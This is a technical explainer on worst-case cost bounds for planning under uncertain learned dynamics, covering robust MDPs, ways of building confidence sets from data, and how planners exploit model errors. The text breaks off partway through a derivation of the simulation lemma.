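# Worst-case cost bounds for planning with uncertain learned dynamics, over finite and infinite horizons

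## What a worst-case cost bound claims

A worst-case cost bound is an upper limit on a plan's cost that holds under all dynamics consistent with the available data. The plan may be a maintenance schedule, a route for an aircraft or a controller that keeps a vehicle on course. Such bounds matter when a planner, usually a computer program, predicts the results of its actions with a model fitted to past observations, because errors in the model can give a plan a low predicted cost when its actual cost is high.

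In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui keep a whole set of models and judge each plan by its cost under the model where that cost is highest. They argue against simply treating the best-fitting model as true and minimising the cost it predicts, because the best plan is often very sensitive to the probabilities in the model, and estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate.

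### States, actions, costs and models

At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the system is in a state $s_t$, which contains enough information that knowing the earlier steps would not improve the prediction of the next state. The planner applies an action $u_t$ and incurs a nonnegative stage cost $c(s_t, u_t)$. A dynamics model then gives either a single next state or a probability $P(s' \mid s, u)$ for each possible next state $s'$. The version with probabilities is a Markov decision process.

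When a problem has few states and actions, counting is enough to learn a dynamics model, as *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains. The estimate of $P(s' \mid s, u)$ is the fraction of times in the past that taking $u$ in $s$ led to $s'$. With many or continuous states, researchers fit a function, often a neural network, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Either method yields one best-fitting model, called the nominal model $\hat P$.

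A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and treats it the same way at every step; the most general kind uses the whole history of states and actions. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under model $P$ is

$$J_H(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t, u_t)\right].$$

The expectation averages over random transitions, so it can be dropped when the dynamics are deterministic. The cost-to-go at step $t$ is the part of the sum from $t$ onward, so it equals the current stage cost plus the cost-to-go one step later. Most of the methods for computing bounds use that identity.

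Three objectives are common when the horizon is infinite. The discounted cost multiplies the cost of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so the sum cannot exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if no step costs more than $c_{\max}$. The total cost adds up all stage costs without discounting, and is finite only if they shrink fast enough. The average cost is the long-run cost per step, which can be finite when the total is not.

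What remains is the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of models that the data and prior assumptions leave possible. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a simple example: all transition probabilities within some distance $\epsilon$ of the estimated ones, with a smaller $\epsilon$ for transitions that have more observations behind them. The worst-case cost of $\pi$ is the maximum over this set,

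$$W_H(\pi) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_H(\pi, P),$$

and any number $B \ge W_H(\pi)$ is a valid bound. Validity is cheap, since a huge $B$ is valid too. Much of the technical effort goes into finding a $B$ that is both computable and close to $W_H(\pi)$.

The bound is guaranteed only if the true model lies in $\mathcal{P}$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, takes the set to be a confidence region, which contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. The bound then holds with at least that probability, because the maximum cost over the set is at least the true cost whenever the set contains the true model. The probability is over the random collection of data, so if the collected dataset produces a set that excludes the true model, the bound may fail on every later run.

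Two lines of work supply most of the theory. In operations research, Satia and Lave studied decision processes with imprecisely known probabilities in 1973, and the modern theory of robust Markov decision processes dates from two 2005 journal papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The two papers were largely independent. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the 2002 technical report behind his paper, Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the efficient computations and claims as his own the proof that the recursion gives the worst case. In control engineering, the corresponding method is min-max model predictive control, in which the controller plans against the worst model, applies the first action and plans again. The 1996 paper by Kothare and colleagues is a standard reference. Operations researchers mostly treat problems with finitely many states and random transitions,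 while control engineers mostly treat problems with continuous states and either unknown parameters or bounded disturbances.

### A machine and a control system

Consider a machine that costs 0 per step while it works and 1 per step once it breaks. A broken machine stays broken. The machine works at step 0, and its estimated probability of breaking down is 0.01 per step, but this estimate comes from short records that are compatible with any true value $p$ between 0 and 0.02. The uncertainty set is therefore the interval from 0 to 0.02, with one complete dynamics model for each $p$. The owner has nothing to decide, so the only policy is to let the machine run.

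The second system has a continuous state and lets the planner choose an action. Its state is a single number $x$, such as the tilt of a pole that a motor keeps upright, and it starts at $x = 1$. The next state is $a x + u$, where $u$ is the push from the motor. The planner knows only that the coefficient $a$ lies between 1.0 and 1.2, with a nominal value of 1.1. The stage cost is $x^2$. Without a push, the tilt stays the same if $a = 1.0$ and grows if $a$ is larger. A planner who trusted the nominal model would apply $u = -1.1x$, which brings the pole upright in one step if $a$ is exactly 1.1 and leaves some tilt otherwise.

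### Three numbers that go by similar names

The worst-case cost $W_H(\pi)$ belongs to one particular policy, perhaps one that somebody obtained by optimising against the nominal model and now wants to check. The lowest worst-case cost that any policy achieves is a different number,

$$W_H^* = \min_{\pi} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_H(\pi, P).$$

Since $W_H^* \le W_H(\pi)$ for every $\pi$, a reported value of $W_H^*$ is a guarantee only for a policy that attains the minimum. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore give separate recursions for $W_H^*$ and $W_H(\pi)$.

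Then there is the loss, or regret, against a planner who knew the true dynamics from the start:

$$L_H(\pi) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left[ J_H(\pi, P) - \min_{\pi'} J_H(\pi', P) \right].$$

Minimising the loss and minimising the worst-case cost can lead to opposite decisions. Take a single choice between a cautious and a risky action, with two possible models, A and B:

| Action | Cost under A | Cost under B | Worst-case cost | Largest loss |
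|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Risky | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

A planner who knew whether A or B was true would incur a cost of 1 under A and 6 under B. The cautious action has the lower worst-case cost, but if A is true it costs 5 more than the best available action. The risky action never costs more than 1 above the best available. Someone who has to set money aside needs the worst-case cost. The loss relative to the best available action is more useful to someone deciding whether better data would be worth buying.

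If costs are non-negative, the loss never exceeds the worst-case cost, so a bound on the cost also bounds the loss. The converse fails for the machine, whose loss is zero for every $p$ because knowing $p$ would not give its owner anything better to do, but whose worst-case cost grows with the horizon. In the control system, a planner who knew $a$ would incur only the unavoidable first cost of 1, so the loss of any policy is its worst-case cost minus 1.

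A related quantity in the machine-learning literature is the gap between a policy's value in the learned model and its value in the real environment, which Luo and colleagues call the value evaluation error. Adding an upper bound on this gap to the cost that the nominal model predicts gives an upper bound on the policy's real cost.

### Random events and unknown probabilities

An owner who knew that the breakdown probability was exactly 0.01 still could not say at which step the machine would break. More records will not remove this randomness, but they will narrow the interval of possible probabilities, now 0 to 0.02, which expresses ignorance of the model. Iyengar follows a convention from decision analysis, in which "uncertainty" means random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" means unknown probabilities. Other authors use "uncertainty" for both. In the formula for $W_H(\pi)$,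 the expectation accounts for the randomness and the maximum over $\mathcal{P}$ accounts for the ignorance.

$W_H(\pi)$ therefore bounds the average cost over many runs, and a single run can cost much more. Markov's inequality gives a general but weak guarantee for single runs. For every model in the set, the chance that a run costs at least $k$ times $W_H(\pi)$ is at most $1/k$, so as many as one run in ten could still cost at least ten times the bound.

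Minimising the worst expected cost is not enough for some purposes, such as handling adversarial attacks and system failures. For these, *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon* (Dave, Faros and colleagues, 2023) instead minimises the largest cost that can occur. Its planner has no probabilities, only the set of values that each disturbance may take, and it minimises the maximum cost over all those values.

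The drawback of this stronger guarantee is that it doesn't account for how likely the worst outcome is. The machine's cost is largest when it breaks at the first opportunity, and that largest cost is the same whether the chance of a breakdown is 0.02 or one in a billion. Bounds on the realised cost therefore make most sense where disturbances have hard limits and nobody can put credible probabilities on them. In the control system, nothing is random once $a$ is fixed, so the worst expected cost and the worst realised cost are equal.

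### One unknown model, or a new one at every step

Researchers often describe the maximum over $\mathcal{P}$ as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary who knows the policy picks the dynamics that maximize the policy's cost. This description does not specify how often the adversary may pick. The formula for $W_H(\pi)$ assumes a fixed adversary, who picks one model for the whole run. A time-varying adversary may pick a new model from the same set at every step, possibly in response to what has happened so far.

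The worst-case cost is at least as high when the adversary can change the model at each step as when it must keep one model throughout, because the time-varying adversary can also choose the same model at every step. This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the lowest worst-case cost over all policies.

The worst-case cost can be much higher when the adversary may change the model at every step than when it must keep one model fixed. Restated in terms of costs, an example from Grand-Clément has two states and no choice of action. A step costs 1 if the state changes and 0 if it stays the same. One model always sends the system to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the uncertainty set contains both models and all their mixtures. The system starts in the first state. A time-varying adversary can alternate between the two pure models so that the state changes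 at every step, and ten steps cost 10. A fixed adversary must use the same mixture at every step, with some probability $\lambda$ of going to the first state. The expected cost of ten steps is then $(1-\lambda) + 9 \cdot 2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is at most about 5.

The appropriate adversary depends on whether the breakdown probability changes over time. If the machine has a single breakdown probability that its owner doesn't know, the fixed adversary describes the situation exactly. If the machine wears out, the probability drifts, and only the time-varying bound still applies, provided the probability stays within the set. Iyengar concedes that the true probabilities are fixed in many applications, and that the time-varying model is then inappropriate.

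Researchers use the time-varying model mainly because it is easier to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for a general uncertainty set, evaluating a single policy against an adversary that must keep the dynamics fixed can be NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Nilim and El Ghaoui build the set assuming fixed dynamics, because this makes statistical confidence regions much easier to obtain, and then solve the time-varying problem over that set. The result is still a valid bound for the fixed problem, though it may be loose.

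Besides loosening the bound, letting the adversary choose the model again at each step can keep the planner from learning about it during the run. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, again put in terms of costs, the system keeps returning to a start state with two actions. One action leads to a good state that costs 0, the other to a bad state that costs 1, and the two possible models differ only in which action is the good one. Against a fixed adversary, the planner can toss a coin on the first visit, see where the action leads, and choose correctly from then on, for an expected cost of 0.5 over ten visits. A stationary policy can't use that observation, so it can do no better than toss a coin on every visit, for an expected cost of 5. If the adversary may pick again before each toss, the first visit gives no information about the second, and no policy, stationary or not, can guarantee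 an expected cost below 5.

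## Building a set of possible dynamics from data

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ must contain the true dynamics and should contain few other models, because extra models can only raise the worst-case cost. Its size depends on the amount of data and on the assumptions the designer is willing to make about the data. For problems with finitely many states, many of the constructions come from research on exploration. Algorithms of the UCRL family (upper confidence reinforcement learning) build a set of plausible models and act as if the most favourable one were true, which leads them to try actions whose effects are still unclear. A cautious planner can use the same set but plan for the least favourable model.

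### Balls around observed frequencies

Suppose a planner has taken action $u$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, and $m$ next states are possible. Let $\hat p$ be the list of observed frequencies and $p$ the list of true probabilities. The L1 distance between two such lists is the sum of the absolute differences, and the simplest uncertainty set contains every $p$ within some L1 distance $\epsilon$ of $\hat p$. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022) derives the radius from a standard inequality,

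$$\Pr\left(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \epsilon\right) \le (2^m - 2)\, e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The inequality assumes that the $n$ outcomes are independent draws from one distribution that never changes. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $\beta$ gives the radius

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^m-2}{\beta}}.$$

Halving the radius takes four times as much data. Because of the factor $2^m$, the required number of observations grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible next states.

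The machine has two possible next states, working and broken. If the estimate of its breakdown probability is off by 0.01, the estimate of its probability of continuing to work is also off by 0.01, so the L1 distance is 0.02. The interval from 0 to 0.02 around the estimate of 0.01 is therefore an L1 ball of radius 0.02. For 95% confidence, the formula gives $n = 2\ln(40)/0.02^2$, or about 18,400 observations, each of one step that starts with a working machine. Since a broken machine stays broken, the owner would need records from many identical machines, with about 184 breakdowns among them.

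A larger problem might have 1,000 state-action pairs, and the bound on the cost holds only if all 1,000 balls contain the true distributions. The probability that at least one ball fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so we give each ball a failure probability of $0.05/1000$. With two outcomes per pair, each pair then needs about 53,000 observations, or 53 million in total. The number per pair grows by less than a factor of three because it depends on $\beta$ only logarithmically.

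### Rare events need fewer observations

The L1 inequality has to hold for every $p$, including $p = 0.5$, where observed frequencies fluctuate most. The standard deviation of a frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about five times smaller at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.5$. An inequality that fully used this difference could require only about one twenty-fifth of the data at $p = 0.01$.

*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) builds its sets from an inequality that contains the observed variance. For a single probability, one common form of the empirical Bernstein inequality is

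$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat p(1-\hat p)\ln(3/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{3\ln(3/\beta)}{n},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\beta$. With only two outcomes, the owner of the machine can do better still and compute an exact interval from the binomial distribution. That interval leaves out a value of $p$ if the recorded number of breakdowns would be improbably high or improbably low under it, with a chance below $\beta/2$ in either direction. Eight breakdowns in 800 observations give an interval from about 0.004 to just under 0.02.

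If the observed breakdown frequency is 0.01, keeping $p$ between 0 and 0.02 with 95% confidence takes roughly this many observations per pair:

| Construction | One pair | 1,000 pairs at once |
|---|---|---|
| L1 inequality | 18,400 | 53,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | 2,700 | 7,300 |
| Exact binomial interval | 800 | 2,800 |

The difference is largest for events that have never been observed. According to *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), the error allowed for a transition never observed in $n$ trials is of order $1/n$ under variance-aware bounds, but can be of order $\sqrt{S/n}$ under the L1 inequality, where $S$ is the number of states. After about 180 machine-steps without a breakdown, the upper end of the exact interval for the breakdown probability falls to 0.02, while the L1 inequality requires 4,600 steps to give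 the same bound.

The exact interval applies to two outcomes. With more than two, a designer can bound each next state's probability separately, as *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does, or bound the probability of every subset of next states, as in the 2019 work. Either way, the allowed failure probability must be divided among more intervals.

### One constraint on all probabilities together

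Instead of one ball per state-action pair, a designer can use a single condition on the whole model. The likelihood of a model is the probability that it assigns to the recorded data. A joint likelihood region contains every model whose log-likelihood is at most a fixed amount below that of the best-fitting model. With $n_{s,u}$ observations of each pair, the condition is

$$\sum_{s,u} n_{s,u}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_{s,u}\,\|\,p_{s,u}) \le \tfrac12\,\chi^2_{d,\,1-\beta}.$$

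Here $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the probabilities $p$ fit the frequencies $q$. The right-hand side is half a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, and $d$ is the number of free probabilities in the model. This threshold comes from a large-sample approximation, so the coverage is approximately $1-\beta$. For the machine alone, the threshold is 1.92, and about 620 observations are enough.

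The joint region gives a tighter bound than separate intervals on a cost that adds up over many machines, and a looser one on a cost that depends on a single machine. For example, with 1,000 machines of different types, each with 2,800 observations and an observed breakdown frequency of 0.01, the joint threshold is about 537. If all the breakdown probabilities rise by the same amount, none can go above about 0.012. If 999 of them stay at their estimates, the last can reach 0.21. Separate exact intervals allow every machine's probability to reach 0.02 at once, but never more.

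The region also makes planning computationally harder. Wang and Si (2026) point out in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* that moving one probability away from its estimate limits how far the others can move from theirs. The region is therefore not rectangular, meaning that the dynamics at one state cannot vary independently of those at other states, and the usual state-by-state recursions fail.

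### Linear systems with bounded noise

For continuous states, where counting is no use, control engineers often assume a linear form. Xie, Berberich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Data-Driven Min-Max MPC for Linear Systems*, consider

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown and the noise $w_t$ is unknown but never exceeds a known size. In the simplest case the bound is $\|w_t\| \le \epsilon$. Each recorded transition rules out the matrices that would have required more noise than that, and the uncertainty set contains whatever is left:

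$$\mathcal{C} = \left\{(A,B) : \|x_{i+1} - A x_i - B u_i\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every recorded step } i\right\}.$$

This is the set-membership method. If the noise bound and the linear form are right, the true matrices are certain to be in $\mathcal{C}$, so the method involves no confidence level.

Suppose that in the records the pole moved from $x = 1$ to 1.1 without a push, and that gusts of air could have shifted it by at most 0.1 either way. Then $a$ lies between 1.0 and 1.2, which is the uncertainty set of the running example. If the pole had started at $x = 2$, the same gusts would leave an interval half as wide, because the effect of $a$ would have been twice as large relative to the noise.

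Repeating the experiment from $x = 1$ narrows the interval only if the gusts vary. If the largest and smallest recorded gusts are $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$, the remaining interval has width $0.2 - (w_{\max} - w_{\min})$. If the real gusts never exceed 0.05 in either direction, the interval can't become narrower than 0.1, however many times we repeat the experiment. An overcautious noise bound thus leaves uncertainty that more data can't remove, whereas an L1 ball keeps shrinking as data accumulate.

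With many records, $\mathcal{C}$ is an intersection of many regions and awkward to optimise over. Xie and colleagues write each condition as a quadratic inequality and add the inequalities up with non-negative weights $\tau_i$. For the pole, the sum is

$$\sum_i \tau_i\left[\epsilon^2 - (x_{i+1} - a x_i - u_i)^2\right] \ge 0.$$

Any $a$ that satisfies all the separate conditions also satisfies their weighted sum, so each choice of weights gives a single, simpler region that contains the whole set. The algorithm searches for good weights and a good controller at the same time.

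### Gaussian-process bands

Some systems have no convenient linear form. Gaussian-process regression fits a smooth function to the data and gives, for every state-action pair $z$, a prediction $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ that is small near recorded points and large far from them. The uncertainty set contains every function $f$ that stays inside a band around the prediction:

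$$|f(z) - \mu_n(z)| \le b_n\,\sigma_n(z) \quad \text{for all } z, \qquad b_n = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\beta)\right)}.$$

In this standard choice of $b_n$, $R$ is the scale of the noise, $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ observations could provide about the function, and $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is. If the norm is indeed at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the band contains the true function for all $z$ and all $n$ at once. A state with several components needs one band for each, with $\beta$ divided among them.

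With $B = R = 1$, $\gamma_n = 10$ and 95% confidence, $b_n$ is about 6.3, which makes the band more than three times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval of two standard deviations. The value of $B$ is the most important assumption, and data cannot confirm it, because the true function could bend sharply between two neighbouring recorded points.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration makes no assumption about the shape of the dynamics and works with any predictor $\hat f$, including a neural network. The designer keeps $n$ transitions out of the training data and computes the prediction error on each. Let $q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$-th smallest error; for $n = 999$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is the 950th. The error on a new transition is then at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. The uncertainty set at each step is a ball of radius $q$ around the predicted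 next state.

The guarantee requires the new transition and the held-out ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It also holds only on average over transitions, so a single radius can be far too large in common states and too small in rare ones while still covering 95% of transitions on average.

For a plan of $H$ steps, all $H$ errors must stay below the radius. Dividing $\beta$ equally among the steps works if exchangeability holds at each step, but a finite radius then requires at least $H/\beta - 1$ held-out transitions, or 1,999 for 100 steps at 95%. Alternatively, the designer can record whole runs under the intended policy and calibrate the largest error in each run, which requires at least 19 runs at 95%. Neither method covers an infinite horizon, because the first requires more transitions as $H$ grows and the second would require infinitely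 long runs.

### Ensembles of neural networks

With high-dimensional states, a common practice is to train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, do this in a planner of the TD-MPC family. These planners simulate a few steps with a learned dynamics model and add a learned value function, which estimates everything that happens afterwards. Four dynamics networks and two value networks give eight estimates of a plan's return, the total reward that the planner tries to maximise. The variance of their average is then taken to be

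$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the eight estimates}}{8}.$$

Evers and colleagues acknowledge that this standard deviation is too low, because the formula treats the eight estimates as independent although they share networks. If all the disagreement came from the dynamics networks, for example, there would be only four independent estimates, and it would be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

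Even with a corrected formula, disagreement among the networks would not provide a guarantee. The networks are trained on the same data and usually share an architecture, so they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction where data are missing. The true dynamics can then lie far outside the ensemble's range even though its members agree closely. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, though strong disagreement is still a good reason for caution.

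An ensemble can still help to shape a set whose guarantee comes from conformal calibration. If the designer divides each held-out error by the ensemble's spread at that point and calibrates the ratio, the conformal radius is larger where the networks disagree more. The coverage depends on exchangeability and holds even if the ensemble is poor.

### When the true dynamics lie outside the model class

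Any of these sets can exclude the true dynamics by chance, with a probability that the designer chooses. A set can also exclude them because an assumption is false, in which case the stated probability is not valid.

*Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends set membership to nonlinear systems of the form $x_{t+1} = A Z(x_t) + B u_t + d_t$. The designer supplies $Z$, a fixed dictionary of functions such as sines and squares, and the data restrict $A$ and $B$. The true system is in the resulting set only if the dictionary can express it and the disturbance $d_t$ stays within its bound. Wei and colleagues argue that the first condition is reasonable for mechanical and electrical systems, because engineers can usually derive their equations from physics. For the second, they suggest obtaining the bound from variance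 or quantile analyses or from historical experience. Such a bound is much weaker than a hard limit. For example, a disturbance will exceed its 99% quantile about once in 100 steps.

A wrong noise bound can go unnoticed. Suppose the pole's true coefficient is 1.1, and a second record shows it moving from 2 to 2.26, with a gust of 0.06. Under the correct bound of 0.1, the two records together leave the interval from 1.08 to 1.18. A designer who believed that gusts never exceed 0.03 would get the interval from 1.115 to 1.13, which is narrower but excludes the true coefficient. With a claimed bound of 0.01, no value of $a$ would fit both records, so the designer could tell that something was wrong.

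In the machine example, the assumption of a constant breakdown probability is likely to be wrong. If old machines break down more often than new ones, the interval estimates an average over the ages in the records, and an owner whose machines are all old will pay more than the bound. More data of the same kind make this worse, because they narrow the interval around an average that is too low for old machines.

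Held-out data can reveal a wrong model class if they cover the conditions that matter. The errors then form a pattern. For example, breakdowns may be concentrated among old machines, or prediction errors may all be in the same direction at high speed. With set membership, residuals exceed the noise bound and the set eventually becomes empty. During operation, the discrepancy persists even as more observations come in.

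Wang and Si's planner follows the best policy for one candidate worst-case model while a sequential test checks online whether the observed transitions fit that model. The test limits the chance of rejecting a correct model, no matter how often the planner checks the result. If the test rejects the model, the planner switches to a learning algorithm. Rejecting this one model doesn't show that the set is wrong, since the true dynamics may be another model in it. The set is in doubt only when the data reject every model it contains.

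### When the planner seeks out the model's errors

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to pick plans whose cost the model underestimates, even when the model's errors average zero. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10 and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 7.5 on average, which is 2.5 below the true cost. Errors are usually largest where data are scarce, so minimizing predicted cost tends to lead the planner there.

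Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured a related effect in TD-MPC2, a widely used planner. They compared the value function learned for a policy with that policy's average return over 100 simulated episodes, and repeated this with three random seeds. Value here means reward, so overestimating value corresponds to underestimating cost.

| Simulated task | Action dimensions | Overestimation |
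|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the running task, the planner relied on a value estimate more than 22 times the value that the policy achieved. These figures measure errors in the value function, and Lin and colleagues did not measure the dynamics model's error separately. They attribute the overestimation to a mismatch between two policies. The planner collects the data, but the value function evaluates a separate policy network whose actions are rare in those data, so errors in the estimated values of those actions go uncorrected. Their remedy penalises the policy network for departing from the planner's recorded actions. It greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks and more than doubled average performance on the humanoid benchmark. On two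 of the tasks, a version that simply imitated the recorded actions did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the gain came from staying close to the data.

An older remedy is to rely on the model for only a few steps at a time. The MBPO method (Janner et al., 2019) starts short simulated runs from states that the real system has visited, so errors have little time to build up.

Evers and colleagues penalise disagreement. In terms of costs, their planner minimises the predicted cost plus $\kappa\hat\sigma$, with $\kappa = 10$, when it replans from stored states to produce training targets for its policy network. In tests on eight tasks with eight seeds each, the penalty helped only on tasks where an episode can end early, for instance because the robot falls. On a humanoid walking task they compared values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 30; 10 worked best, and 30 was still better than no penalty.

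The evidence on the ensemble itself is mixed. Evers and colleagues report that adding two, four or eight dynamics networks to an existing planner improved a measure of learning speed by 10%, 22% and 33% over five tasks. But *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis on the same method, found no statistically significant gain from the ensemble alone. A bound would require measuring how often the true cost stays below the penalised prediction, but these experiments only measure how fast a robot learns.

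A set that covers all state-action pairs at once protects against a planner favouring actions because they are poorly tested. With 1,000 pairs, two possible outcomes each and 95% confidence overall, a pair observed five times or fewer has an L1 radius above 2, the largest possible distance, so its set excludes no distribution over outcomes. The worst case for a barely tested action is then as bad as possible, and a planner that minimises worst-case cost has no reason to prefer it. Conformal calibration lacks this protection because its radius depends on exchangeability, which fails when the planner chooses unusual actions.

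Ordinary held-out tests tend to miss this failure because held-out transitions come from the same behaviour as the training data, so the model may predict them very well. The failure appears once the planner acts, when its chosen plans cost more than predicted much more often than they cost less. New data from those plans usually correct the model where it was too optimistic, but errors about states the planner never visits remain.

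### When one confidence level serves at every time

The 95% refers to the collection of the data, so a set computed once before the run keeps its 95% guarantee over an infinite run if the dynamics never change. A planner that keeps learning rebuilds its set as observations arrive. Each 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing $p$, but this planner depends on every interval containing $p$.

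If data collection continues indefinitely, an interval that always extends a fixed number of standard errors either way, whether two or ten, will with probability 1 exclude the true probability at some point. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the observed frequency and the true probability, measured in standard errors, keeps returning to values near $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. This quantity grows extremely slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number.

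A time-uniform confidence set fixes this by promising

$$\Pr\left(p \in C_n \ \text{ for all } n \ge 1\right) \ge 1-\beta.$$

A bound that holds for all $n$ simultaneously is useful on shorter runs too. A planner decides from earlier results how often to try an action, so the number of observations is random, and a guarantee for one $n$ fixed in advance doesn't apply. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* treats the outcomes of successive visits to a state-action pair as the start of an infinite sequence of independent draws. The simultaneous bound applies to every initial segment of that sequence, so it holds for however many visits the planner makes.

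The simplest construction assigns each time its own failure probability, with a total below $\beta$. In *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014), the failure probability in the $k$-th episode is proportional to $1/k^2$. If the owner of the machine allows a failure probability of $\beta/(2n^2)$ after $n$ observations, the total stays below $\beta$, but the L1 inequality then requires about 140,000 observations for radius 0.02 instead of 18,400. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* divides the failure probability over time steps instead of visits, so the set for a pair slowly widens again once the planner stops visiting it.

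Better inequalities recover most of the loss. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* groups the observation counts into blocks of growing length and pays for each block once, a technique called peeling. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a time-uniform bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every $n$ satisfies

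$$n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_n\,\|\,p) \le \ln\frac1\beta + (m-1)\ln\left(e\left(1+\frac{n}{m-1}\right)\right).$$

If the observed breakdown frequency is 0.01, this places the machine's breakdown probability between 0 and 0.02 after about 3,900 observations. If the intervals for 1,000 pairs must all hold at once, it takes about 6,300 observations per pair, less than an eighth of the 53,000 that the L1 inequality requires for a guarantee at a single time.

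Guarantees in this literature vary in what they promise, and some do not suit a cost bound. The version of UCRL in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses an L1 radius of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{S\ln(SAHK/\beta)}{n}}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. The designer has to fix $K$ in advance, so the set covers a run of known length, and the radius becomes infinite as $K$ does. The algorithm in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* has no such limit, but its guarantee becomes useful only late. The chance that its region excludes the truth at any time from step $T$ onward is at most $2/T$ times the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 pairs, that falls to 5% only at step 40,000. This is good enough for an exploration algorithm that aims at low long-run regret, but a bound on the total cost has to hold from the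 first step.

Testing any one set on held-out data will not reveal that a confidence level was reused, because each set alone has the coverage it claims. The contradiction appears online, when the interval after 10,000 observations excludes values that the interval after 20,000 readmits, or when the two don't overlap at all. With a time-uniform construction, the planner can keep only the models that belong to every set so far, and the true model remains among them with probability at least $1-\beta$. Set membership allows the same running intersection without any correction for time, as long as the noise bound holds at every step. Gaussian noise will eventually exceed any fixed bound.

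## A first bound from the one-step prediction error

If every L1 ball in an uncertainty set has radius $\epsilon$, the nominal model's probabilities at each state-action pair differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon$ in total. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to analyse exploration, turns this one-step error into a bound on the cost of a whole run. The bound depends only on $\epsilon$, the horizon and the range of the stage costs, so it is easy to compute, but it ignores anything else the planner knows about the problem.

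The original lemma assumed a bound on the error in each transition probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) notes that later authors replaced this condition with a bound on the L1 distance. The change matters in large problems, because with $S$ states an error of $\epsilon$ in each probability can add up to an L1 distance of $S\epsilon$.

### The linear bound

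Fix a policy $\pi$, and suppose that the stage costs are known and lie between 0 and 1. Let $V_t(s)$ be the cost-to-go from state $s$ at step $t$ under the true model $P$, and $\hat V_t(s)$ the same quantity under the nominal model $\hat P$. The stage cost at step $t$ is the same in both, so

$$V_t(s) - \hat V_t(s) = \sum_{s'} \left[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\right] V_{t+1}(s') + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\left[V_{t+1}(s') - \hat V_{t+1}(s')\right],$$

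where the probabilities are those of the action that $\pi$ takes in $s$.

The first sum is the effect of the model's error at this step. An L1 distance of $\epsilon$ means that the model has put at most $\epsilon/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states, since the distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess. With $H-t-1$ steps left after this one, a wrong next state changes the cost-to-go by at most $H-t-1$. The first sum is therefore at most $(\epsilon/2)(H-t-1)$. The second sum is an average of the differences one step later, so we can apply the same argument to it. Adding up all the steps gives

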